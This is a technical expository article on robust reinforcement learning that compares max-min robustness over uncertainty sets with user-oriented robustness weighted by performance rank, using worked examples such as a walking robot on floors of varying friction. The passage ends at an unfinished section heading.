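# Max-min and user-oriented robustness in reinforcement learning: what "worst performance" means when a policy must generalise

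## Policies, environments and three meanings of worst performance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state of the task. Engineers have used such policies to play computer games, control robots and drive vehicles. A policy that works well in its training environment often fails in a slightly different one, such as one with a more slippery floor, a heavier load or a new maze layout. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of policies that keep working across such differences.

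The traditional measure is max-min robustness, under which the designer fixes a set of environments in advance and prefers the policy with the highest result in its worst environment of that set. In *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), You, Yu and colleagues argue that this is often too conservative, because in many applications the worst case, such as extreme weather for a self-driving car, hardly ever happens. They propose user-oriented robustness, which ranks environments by how well the policy does in them and gives the low ranks as much extra weight as the user wants. Both measures concern how badly a policy can do, but "worst performance" has at least three meanings, and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

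### Return and the environment parameter

Take a simulated two-legged robot that has to learn to walk. The state is the position and speed of its body and joints, an action is a set of motor commands, and the reward at each step grows with the distance covered. One attempt, from the start until the robot falls or time runs out, is an episode. The return of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

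J(π, p) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. E is the average over all the randomness in an episode.

The remaining symbol, p, is the environment parameter, which distinguishes the environments in a family. For the walking robot, p is the friction of the floor. The task stays the same when p changes, but the physics changes, and so does the return that a given policy earns. You et al. test a robot of this kind, in the Walker 2d task, at frictions between 0.5 and 1.1. They also vary the density of its body, so p can be a list of several numbers. The values of p can also have no natural order. In Procgen, a suite of video games, p is the seed number from which the software generates a level.

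Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this parameter the context and require it to stay constant within an episode. You and colleagues also assume this, and that nobody knows p while the policy is running, so the robot has to walk without a reading of the floor's friction.

The environment distribution D describes how often each environment in the family occurs. For the walking robot, You and colleagues draw friction from a bell curve centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at 0.5 and 1.1. Only about 2 per cent of draws fall below 0.6, so slippery floors are rare.

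### Training environments and held-out environments

If the robot trains on a single floor, its return on that floor reveals little about the next one. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticised what was then common practice in the field, which was to judge algorithms by their training return alone. The remedy comes from the rest of machine learning. Researchers set some environments aside, never train on them, and use them only for testing. The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap:

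gap(π) = average J(π, p) over training environments − average J(π, p) over held-out environments

The distance between the training and held-out environments matters a lot. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses three versions of each task. The first keeps every parameter at its default value, the second draws parameters from a range around the default, and the third, an extreme version, draws them from intervals just outside that range. Testing inside the training range is interpolation, and testing outside it is extrapolation. For the walking robot, a policy trained on frictions from 0.5 to 1.1 interpolates at 0.73 and extrapolates at 0.4.

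A policy can perform worse in testing than in training even when it doesn't have to extrapolate. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that maximises its return on a limited number of training environments typically overfits to them, even when the test environments come from the same distribution. It learns habits that work in those particular environments.

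The gap is hard to interpret by itself. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random will have a gap close to zero because it is equally bad everywhere, and a small gap may only mean that the held-out environments were easier. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore recommends measuring a random policy's return on the same levels and comparing both the training and held-out returns with it. A more important limitation for studying worst performance is that the gap is a difference between two averages, so it can hide a total failure in one environment. If the robot earns nothing on one held-out floor in a hundred and walks perfectly on the other ninety-nine, the held-out average falls by only 1 per cent and the gap barely changes.

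Domain randomisation is a common way to make policies less dependent on one environment. At the start of each episode, the training program draws p from a chosen distribution and holds it fixed until the episode ends. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) does this for a controller that damps vibration in cars. The ranges can be wide. *Pro-HOI* (2026), which presents a system for humanoid robots that handle objects, draws static friction between 0.3 and 1.6 and scales the object's mass by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Designers hope that a real floor will resemble something in the simulated range.

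With N training environments p₁ to p_N, each equally likely, domain randomisation maximises the average return:

(1/N) × [J(π, p₁) + … + J(π, p_N)]

A policy trained to maximise average performance can still fail badly in rare conditions. A type of floor that appears in 2 per cent of episodes has a weight of only 2 per cent in the average, so training gains little from preventing falls there if doing so slows the robot on every other floor. Yonezawa and colleagues remark that widening the range of training environments makes the learning problem harder and tends to produce overly cautious policies.

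### Where the spread in returns comes from

Suppose the robot covers forty metres in one test and four in the next. The drop has three possible causes, and we cannot distinguish them if we change everything between the two tests.

Two walks with the same policy can end differently because of noise within one environment or because the floors differ. Zhao and colleagues distinguish noise, which enters at every time step through the sensors, motors or surroundings, from parameters such as friction and mass, which stay fixed while the robot is in one environment. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a way to separate the two effects by drawing several environments, running the same policy several times in each, and averaging the results within each environment. If there are enough runs for the noise to cancel, any remaining variation between the averages is due to the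 environments.

The remaining possibility is that the two tests used different policies. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same environments produce different policies because the neural network's initial settings and the order of its experience depend on a random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten policies for a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they appeared, in a statistical test, to come from different distributions.

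Work on a real robot arm shows how hard it can be to separate the sources of variation. The policies in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) learned by copying human demonstrations, not from rewards, but the measurement problem is the same. When the experimenters tested saved policies a second time, the number of successes out of ten changed by two on average, and 40 of 120 placements had a different outcome. Two policies trained with different seeds would have to differ by more than this retest variation before anyone could attribute the difference to the seed.

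For readers who like a formula, the law of total variance splits the spread exactly. Let G be the discounted sum of rewards in a single episode, let π vary over training runs, and let p vary over D independently of the run. Then

Var(G) = E[Var(G | π, p)] + E_π[Var_p J(π, p)] + Var_π(E_p[J(π, p)])

The terms on the right measure, in order, chance within an environment, differences between environments for a given policy, and differences in average return between training runs. The last term misses differences between runs that cancel out in the average over D. For example, policies from two runs may have the same average return even though one falls on slippery floors and the other on sticky ones.

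The same care applies to any statistic of the low end. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) use the mean over the worst fraction α of cases, known as the worst-α average or CVaR (conditional value at risk). They compute it over the final results of different training runs and, separately, over repeated episodes of one fixed policy. Others may compute it over environments. All three are called CVaR, but they measure different things. Luck also affects a ranking of environments, because one unlucky episode can make an environment look bad. This is largely why You and colleagues average many episodes before ranking.

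### Three meanings of "worst performance"

From here on the "cases" are environments, and J(π, p) has already averaged out the chance within each of them.

In max-min robustness, worst performance is the policy's return in the worst member of a set of environments fixed beforehand, however unlikely that member is. Work on robust Markov decision processes uses this criterion, with a set containing every transition law the designer considers plausible. If the set is all frictions from 0.5 to 1.1, a policy's worst performance is its lowest return at any friction in that range. That friction may differ between policies, since one gait slips on ice and another trips on rubber. The range is the same for every policy, though, and the designer can search it.

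Worst performance can also mean the low end of the returns over a known distribution, in which case the probabilities matter. In an invented example, the walking robot has two policies. The bold one earns 1,000 on every floor with friction of at least 0.6 and 200 on anything more slippery. The careful one earns 600 everywhere. Judged by the worst floor in the set, the careful policy is better, by 600 to 200. But under the bell curve described above, the bold policy averages about 983. Over the worst tenth of floors it still averages about 830, because it earns 1,000 on most of them. The careful policy has the higher average only over roughly the worst 4 per cent of floors or less.

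You and colleagues define this meaning. Their measure is an average over D in which each environment's weight depends on its performance rank. At the extremes, the weights give either the plain average or the performance in the single worst environment. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the worst case, the average, the percentile and CVaR as different ways to summarise the distribution of a policy's performance. The probabilities in that paper represent uncertainty about a system's exact transition law, whereas You and colleagues use them to represent how often each environment occurs. The arithmetic is similar, but a user should know which is meant before choosing weights.

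A policy can score low because the environment is hard for any policy or because its training did not prepare it for that environment. For example, no policy walks fast on a nearly frictionless floor, but a particular policy may also fall on an ordinary floor because it never learned to walk there. Neither the minimum over a set nor a weighting by rank separates these two causes. When the low scores come from gaps in training, worst performance means the low end of the returns in environments on which the policy never trained. You et al. do not define this meaning, which combines points from several papers on generalisation, including the concern of Packer et al. with edge cases that are absent from training but unavoidable in deployment.

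*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. In its training zoos, it learned to read a hand-drawn map and go straight to the right enclosure, and it never made a mistake. In new zoos, it misreads some of the maps. The maps are correct and the otters may be close by, so these zoos need not be hard in any ordinary sense. They are hard for this policy because of the particular maps it learned from, and a zookeeper trained on different maps would probably make mistakes in other zoos.

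The bad environments can differ even between policies with the same training history. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues observe in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that independent runs of one algorithm can reach similar returns but behave differently and fail in different ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same pattern across machine learning more widely, where models that differ only in their random seed and do equally well on ordinary tests perform differently on stress tests.

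A robot trained at friction values of 0.70 and 0.75 will usually manage 0.73, so friction makes the problem look milder than it is. Maze layouts and level seeds do not allow this kind of interpolation, and the levels numbered just before and after a bad one may be easy. Nobody can therefore list the bad environments in advance, as max-min robustness would require for its set. Knowing D is not enough to identify them either, because the training program must run the policy in an environment to rank it. Once that rank affects the policy's next update, the environment is no longer held out.

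## Theory: the worst case over a fixed set of environments

The mathematics of max-min robustness comes largely from operations research, where planners use past records to estimate how a system behaves, then compute the best policy for that estimate. Because small errors in the estimate can ruin the result, some planners began to plan for every model that is plausible given the records.

### The robust Markov decision process

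A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards, discount factor and transition law P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The walking robot on a floor with friction 0.8 is one such process. At friction 0.6 it is another, with the same states and actions but a different transition law. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single law with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible laws. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report that became a journal article in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out the theory at about the same time. The objective is

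max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

This is the max-min criterion, with the whole transition law P in place of the environment parameter. One can imagine an opponent, usually called nature, who sees the policy and then picks the transition law under which it performs worst.

Most uncertainty sets consist of a nominal model, such as a simulator, and every law within a chosen distance of it. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) uses three distances. The simplest is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If the simulator gives the robot a 0.2 chance of slipping, a maximum distance of 0.1 allows any chance from 0.1 to 0.3.

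The radius can come from data. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use a history of observations to construct a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a probability the designer specifies. The set's shape also matters. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui argue against giving each transition probability its own interval, because intervals can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

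Without such data, the radius is a setting to tune. Panaganti and Kalathil computed a policy for each of sixteen radii in a small grid game and looked for the radius whose policy won most often across 1,000 perturbed test games. That's a reasonable way to choose a radius, but the test games no longer count as held out.

### The robust Bellman equation and rectangularity

Trying every policy against every law is hopeless even in small tasks. The usual shortcut in a Markov decision process is the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version adds a minimum:

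V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

V(s) is the best worst-case return from state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions allowed after action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.2. Its expected next value is 8. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, the worst allowed distribution shifts 0.1 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, and the expected value falls to 7.

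A computer can start from any guess for V and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge to the right values. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that, for sets based on likelihood, taking the minimum adds little computing time. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) reports that robustness need not require more data either. With total variation distance, learning the robust policy from a simulator takes at most about as many samples as learning an ordinary one. At γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, it takes roughly a tenth as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. With chi-square distance, however, the robust problem can be much harder.

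Iyengar states that the equation gives the true worst-case values if and only if the set 𝒫 is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice at one state and action leaves all its other choices open. 𝒫 must therefore contain every combination of members of the separate sets 𝒫(s, a), much as a rectangle contains every combination of a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Iyengar's proof uses rectangularity to replace nature's joint minimum over present and future choices with a minimum over the present choice, applied to a quantity that already contains the minimum over future ones. This step would fail if making the floor slippery now forced nature to keep it slippery later. Iyengar admits that an adversary with this much freedom is "not always appropriate".

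If one friction value applies to the whole floor, the tile under the left foot cannot be icy while the tile under the right foot is sticky. A designer could include only the transition laws that correspond to real floors, but the worst-case Bellman equation would then no longer hold. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2026) proves that with a finite list of transition laws, finding even a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. Maximising the lowest return over ten training floors is a problem of this type. The paper also refutes earlier claims that a form of gradient descent would reliably find the best policy. In its counterexample, which has only two transition laws, the method gets stuck near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy has a worst-case cost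 of 0.1.

Some models make nature's choices only partly independent. Under s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state, but constraints may link its choices for different actions in the same state. The best policy may then have to randomise, because nature knows the probability of each action but not which one the policy will draw. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) instead uses a factor model, in which all transition probabilities are mixtures of a few shared distributions, so nature's choice of one shared distribution affects many states at once.

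### An unknown constant and a per-step adversary

A small example shows how much rectangularity can change the answer. The robot must take one step across a wet tile without slipping, and must then slip on purpose to slide under a bar. On this floor each step causes a slip with probability p, which is either 0.1 or 0.3, and nobody knows which. The robot succeeds if it stays upright at step one and slips at step two, so its success rate is (1 − p) × p:

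- if p = 0.1 throughout, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- if p = 0.3 throughout, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

The worst success rate over the two possible floors is 0.09. If p can vary between steps, the worst case is p = 0.3 when slipping does harm and p = 0.1 when slipping is needed, which gives a success rate of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The robust Bellman equation also gives 0.07, although p doesn't vary between steps on either floor.

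The value 0.07 is a safe guarantee, since the robot will do at least that well on either floor, but it can still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose another route succeeds with probability 0.08 on any floor. The slide is better on both real floors, where it succeeds with probability 0.09 and 0.21. But a designer who solves the rectangular problem compares 0.07 with 0.08 and rejects the slide.

Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish a static formulation from a game formulation and study how rectangularity connects them. Nilim and El Ghaoui face the same choice, and find a constant transition law more attractive statistically because it is easier to build an accurate confidence region for it. But the problem with a constant law seems hard to solve, so they let the law vary over time and use the result as a bound.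 They prove that in a discounted task the gap between this bound and the constant-law value shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) uses this equivalence to defend a time-varying model for environments that stay fixed throughout an episode. The equivalence doesn't justify that model for the slipping robot, because it concerns changes over time and still allows a different slipping probability in each state. The robot is in one state before the tile and in another before the bar, so the slipping probability can be 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second without either ever changing. Even if the robot repeats the task forever, the computed success rate per round remains 0.07. To get 0.09, the model must include the fact that both states belong to the same floor.

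Rectangularity also removes any benefit from learning about the floor during an episode. On a floor with constant friction, a robot that remembers its last twenty steps can estimate how slippery the floor is and adjust its gait. Under rectangularity, the friction can take any allowed value at each step, so the robot can't use earlier slips to predict the next one. Iyengar proves that in this setting a policy that uses only the current state and time does as well as any policy with memory. A rectangular model may therefore be a poor fit when the designer expects the robot to adapt.

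### Adversarial training as a zero-sum game

The Bellman equation requires a value for every state, which is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact minimum with a second learned policy. They call the original policy μ the protagonist and the new policy ν the adversary. At each time step both observe the state and act, the protagonist by moving the robot's joints and the adversary by pushing on its body. In the two-legged walking task, the adversary applies forces to both feet. Whatever reward the protagonist receives, the adversary receives its negative, which makes this a zero-sum game:

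max over μ of [ min over ν of R(μ, ν) ]

R is the protagonist's expected total reward. Training alternates between improving the protagonist for a number of rounds with the adversary fixed and doing the reverse. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could overfit to its particular pushes. Pinto and colleagues aim for the game's equilibrium but do not compute it exactly, so their method lacks the guarantee that an exact solution of the robust Bellman equation provides.

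They justify pushing the robot by arguing that modelling errors act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles an extra force at the contact points opposing the motion. A designer cannot list every way reality may differ from a simulator, so they propose training against disturbances in general. They hypothesise that a policy that withstands all disturbances will also withstand changes between training and testing.

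The argument is persuasive for friction but weaker for other changes. A heavier torso adds load at the torso, which an adversary that pushes only on the feet can imitate only roughly. A force also cannot easily imitate a new maze layout. The adversary can, however, change its push at every step in response to the robot's posture, which no constant friction or mass can do. Training against it may therefore prepare a robot for attacks it will never meet and still miss some real changes in its environment. Pinto and colleagues tested the hypothesis by varying mass and friction in simulation, where their policies generalised better than ordinary ones.

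The adversary's maximum force acts much like the radius of an uncertainty set. At zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. As the maximum force grows, training concentrates on worse outcomes. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from completing the task.

### The case for max-min

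The strongest mathematical reason to care about the worst case is a theorem by Panaganti and Kalathil on how badly an ordinary policy can do. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. They then prove that there is a task with only two possible transition laws, the nominal P° and an alternative P′, in which

worst-case return of π° ≤ worst-case return of π* − c/(1 − γ)

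Here π° is the best policy for P°, π* is the max-min policy, c is a positive constant, and γ is close enough to 1. The shortfall grows at the same rate as the largest possible return, so in this sense π°'s worst case can be as bad as an arbitrary policy's.

In an invented task that illustrates the theorem, a robot can cross a bridge and earn 1 at every step afterwards, or go around and earn 0.9. The bridge is sound in the nominal model, but in the alternative it collapses and the robot earns nothing more. At γ = 0.99, crossing has a return of about 100 in the nominal model and 0 in the alternative, while going around has a return of about 90 in both. Going around is the robust choice because its worst-case return is about 90 higher, although it earns about 10 less than crossing if the bridge is sound.

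The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that they are common. Panaganti and Kalathil also tried a betting game in which a gambler stakes money on coin flips until she has 100 dollars or nothing. They computed an ordinary policy for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The policy's success rate dropped sharply when they made the coin less favourable, and the robust policy did consistently better.

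Max-min also needs no probabilities over environments. The bold walking policy's average of 983 depended on a bell curve for friction. If the robot is going to a building that nobody has surveyed, there may be no basis for such a curve, but we can still compare the bold policy's worst case of 200 with the careful policy's 600. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call this lack of grounds for assigning probabilities Knightian uncertainty. Their agent averages over possibilities that have probabilities and takes the worst case over those that don't. So far it handles only simple decision problems without changing states, but combining the two methods this way seems sensible for larger problems too.

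Choosing which environments to include in the set still requires some judgement about what is likely, though less than specifying a full distribution does. A designer who includes friction of 0.5 but excludes 0.3 treats the first as possible and the second as not worth guarding against.

### The charge of conservatism

The complaint by You and colleagues that max-min is too conservative is common. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't react to the drone's policy, so planning as if it did may be too cautious. Goyal and Grand-Clément trace some of the excess caution to rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state.

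The size of the set also matters. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) add robustness to a policy after training. Their program uses a learned model to predict the next state, shifts the prediction within a fixed radius towards states of lower value, and plans actions against these pessimistic predictions. For a simulated hopping robot with an altered torso mass, larger radii improved robustness up to a point. Performance held up at radii between 0.045 and 0.075 but declined at 0.12. The designer can change the radius without retraining the policy.

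User-oriented robustness, which contains max-min as a limiting case, answers the complaint by changing the criterion. It is also possible to keep the criterion and remove implausible models from the set, as Hwang and Hong do. They start from a common set in which the nominal law operates with probability 1 − R, and with probability R nature sends the system to any state it likes. In terms of rewards, the robust Bellman equation becomes

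V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) × Σ P°(s′ | s, a) V(s′) } + γR × (lowest V of any state)

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it never affects which action is best. The "robust" policy is therefore just the optimal policy for the nominal model with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − R). This makes it short-sighted, when the designer wanted it to guard against disturbances. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the new factor is 0.891, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for about one hundred-thousandth of its value instead of over a third.

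Hwang and Hong's remedy is to let nature move the system only to neighbouring states, meaning those the nominal model can reach in one step. A gust may push a drone to a nearby position but not across the city. In their grid world with a cliff, squares at the edge now carry the risk of a fall, unlike squares far from it. The last term therefore varies from state to state and can change the policy where the danger is. The remedy adds the assumption that whatever cannot happen in the simulator is unlikely to happen outside it. One version of their algorithm collects the neighbours from transitions it observes in training, so it misses any dangerous transition that never occurred there.

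Abate and colleagues keep the set unchanged and add a criterion for choosing among policies that are equally good in the worst case. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every law in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for policies that are both max-min optimal and best-effort.

The simplest example has two states, with rewards of 0 and 1. From the first state, one action leads to the second state with probability ξ and the other action does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. At ξ = 0, both actions leave the system where it is, so every policy has the same worst-case return of zero. At any other value of ξ, the action with probability 2ξ is better. Max-min alone gives no reason to choose it, but the best-effort requirement does.

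They prove that a policy with both properties always exists when the set is s-rectangular, and they give an algorithm for finding one. The algorithm first computes the max-min optimal policies. If there are several, it keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable law in the set. If these tie, it compares how quickly each policy's return improves as the law moves away from the worst case, and how slowly it falls as the law moves away from the best.

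To test this, Abate and colleagues built slippery grid worlds in which the robot had two ways to make each move. One had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other's probability could be lower but not higher. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such models, tended to return whichever action came first in the file. When the better action came second everywhere, PRISM chose it in 21 to 23 per cent of states. Adding the best-case step raised this to 100 per cent and at most roughly doubled the running time.

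This improvement takes little extra effort, so there is little reason not to use it. It helps most when the set includes an environment where every policy fails, because max-min then cannot distinguish between policies. But it doesn't answer the main complaint, because a best-effort policy of this kind never gives up even a little worst-case return for a large gain elsewhere. The careful walking policy has a higher worst case than the bold one, so there is no tie to break, and the bold policy's better results on ordinary floors don't affect the choice. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case, which would begin to allow such trades.

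### Outside the set

All these guarantees depend on the true environment being in the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui state that their policies tolerate arbitrary changes in the transition probabilities "within given sets", and Panaganti and Kalathil assume that the real system lies within theirs. If the set covers frictions from 0.5 to 1.1, the worst-case return of 600 does not apply to a floor with friction 0.4, where the return could be 590 or zero.

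A confidence region makes the assumption easier to justify, because it contains the true parameters with a known probability. But that probability applies only to the system that produced the data. Ten thousand steps on dry floors give a precise estimate of how a robot slips on dry floors, so the set around that estimate is small. The data give no information about how the robot slips on ice, and collecting more data on dry floors shrinks the set further.

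A larger radius helps only with some kinds of change. Two of the distances in Panaganti and Kalathil's paper, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler, are infinite whenever a law gives positive probability to a transition that the nominal model rules out. A set defined by either distance therefore cannot contain a maze with a gap where the nominal maze has a wall, however large the radius. Total variation allows new transitions, but in a deterministic maze, changing the outcome of a move requires a distance of 1, the largest possible. A designer who doesn't know which walls might move would have to set the radius to 1 at every state and action to cover every possible change. The set would then contain all transition laws, including one that keeps the robot at the entrance forever, so every policy would have the same worst case.

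## Theory: user-oriented robustness and its preference weights

User-oriented robustness starts from the environment distribution D instead of an uncertainty set, so a rare environment can affect the measure without determining it alone.

### Ranks, weights and the metric

You and colleagues begin with the performance rank of an environment p under a policy π:

h(π, p) = ∫ D(p′) × 1[J(π, p′) ≤ J(π, p)] dp′

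The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. So h is the probability that an environment drawn from D gives the policy a return no higher than its return in p. (The printed formula has D(p) where it should have D(p′), since the integral is over p′.) A rank near 0 means that p is one of the policy's worst environments. The same icy floor may have rank 0.02 for a gait that slips and 0.4 for one that shuffles.

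A preference function W turns ranks into weights. It must be non-increasing, so that a worse environment never counts for less than a better one, and its average over all ranks is 1. The metric is

ℰ(π) = ∫ D(p) J(π, p) W(h(π, p)) dp

The plain average corresponds to W = 1 everywhere, and the worst case to a W with all its weight on rank 0. To spare the user from drawing a whole curve, You and colleagues suggest a family with a single number, the robustness degree k:

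W(x) = (k + 1)(1 − x)^k

At k = 0, all ranks have equal weight. At k = 1, the weight falls linearly from 2 at the worst rank to 0 at the best. At k = 21, it starts at 22 and drops below 1 by rank 0.14.

The formula for ℰ breaks down when environments tie. Suppose a policy earns 60 everywhere. Every environment then has rank 1, W(1) is 0 for any k above 0, and the metric comes out as 0 instead of 60. The proofs in the paper's appendix use a version that avoids this:

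ℰ(π) = ∫₀¹ W(x) Q(x) dx

Q(x) is the return at position x when the environments are ordered from worst to best and each occupies an interval whose length equals its probability. Tied environments share their positions, and the constant policy scores 60. The calculations below use this version.

### Two policies in ten environments

Suppose there are ten equally likely environments. Policy A earns 60 in all of them, and policy B earns 100 in nine and 20 in the tenth. B's bad environment occupies the positions from 0 to 0.1, so its share of the weight is

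∫ from 0 to 0.1 of (k + 1)(1 − x)^k dx = 1 − 0.9^(k+1)

B therefore scores 20 + 80 × 0.9^(k+1), while A scores 60 at every k.

| k | Weight on the worst tenth | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60 | 92.0 | B |
| 1 | 19% | 60 | 84.8 | B |
| 5 | 47% | 60 | 62.5 | B |
| 6 | 52% | 60 | 58.3 | A |
| 21 | 90% | 60 | 27.9 | A |

The choice flips at k ≈ 5.6, where 0.9^(k+1) equals one half. Max-min would pick A and the plain average would pick B, but neither would let the user say how close the choice was.

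The metric equals the expected value of the policy's lowest return across k + 1 environments drawn independently from D. The probability that all k + 1 ranks exceed x is (1 − x)^(k+1), so the lowest rank has density (k + 1)(1 − x)^k, which is W. For policy B at k = 1, neither draw is the bad environment with probability 0.81, so the metric is 0.81 × 100 + 0.19 × 20 = 84.8, as in the table.

*Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) had already proposed weighting a policy's returns by percentile over a distribution of Markov decision processes. One of its examples is the worst of N sampled processes, which is the same family with N = k + 1. The weighting therefore predates the metric that You and colleagues call, to the best of their knowledge, the first to bring user preference into robust reinforcement learning. Chen and Bowling left large and continuous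 problems for later work. You and colleagues' additions are training algorithms for neural-network policies with continuous states and actions, and an analysis of what happens when the user knows D poorly or not at all.

### Training with a known distribution

The algorithm for a known D first cuts the range of environment parameters into small blocks, none wider than a chosen diameter δ. It picks one environment to represent each block and computes the block's probability under D. Training then repeats four steps:

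1. Run the current policy in every representative environment and estimate its return there.
2. Sort the blocks from lowest return to highest.
3. Give each block the area under W over the positions it occupies, and add up the weighted returns.
4. Update the policy to increase this sum, using any policy-gradient method (one that adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its score).

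If a policy's return differs by at most j between any two environments in the same block, then replacing every environment by its representative changes each value Q(x) by at most j. The weights average to 1, so the approximation error in ℰ is also at most j, for any k.

You et al. prove that blocks with a diameter proportional to ε are small enough to bring the final policy within ε of the best possible score. With d environment parameters, this takes on the order of 1/ε^d blocks, and the program has to run the policy in every block at each training iteration. Ten divisions per parameter give 100 blocks for friction and density together, the number they use in most of their experiments, but would give a million blocks for six parameters.

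The theorem assumes that step 4 finds a policy within ε/2 of the best for the approximate metric, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. It also assumes that transitions and rewards change smoothly with p. This holds when p is friction but not when p is a level seed, so one level can't represent a block of seeds.

A further condition appears only in the proof. If a single step can multiply a small difference between two runs by a factor L greater than 1, the bound on the difference in returns is finite only when γL is below 1. At γ = 0.99, L must stay below about 1.01. This condition probably fails for a robot close to losing its balance, since a tiny difference in its lean determines whether it falls. The algorithm may still work there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

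Drawing a few environments at each iteration, ranking them among themselves and applying W to that short list takes less computation than running every block, but it biases training towards the average. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022) show this in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* for the losses of ordinary machine-learning models, which they sort and weight in the same way. If only one environment is drawn, it receives the full weight whatever W the user chose, so training maximises the plain average.

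Ties are also a problem here. *SOREL* (2024), which presents another algorithm for sorted and weighted losses, describes how the parameters can oscillate around points where some losses are equal. A small parameter change there swaps the order of two cases and therefore their weights.

### An inaccurate distribution

In practice the user has only an estimate of D. You and colleagues prove that the best policy for the estimate is still within ε of the best for the true D if the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most of order ε^d. This requirement is strict when d is large, but it comes from one special case in the proof, where W has a point mass at rank 0. The estimate must then give some probability to environments near the worst one, and a neighbourhood of radius ε has a probability of only about ε^d.

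For the family with a finite k there is no such lump, and the same proof gives a tolerance of order ε for any d. The constant is easy to work out. An error of κ in total variation shifts any rank by at most κ, no weight exceeds k + 1, and so the score of a fixed policy changes by at most

(k + 1) × κ × (highest return − lowest return)

If returns range from 0 to 1,000 and an estimate misplaces 1 per cent of the probability, the score can be wrong by up to 20 at k = 1 and by up to 220 at k = 21. A user who cares a lot about rare environments therefore needs to know their frequency more accurately.

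### Training from sampled environments

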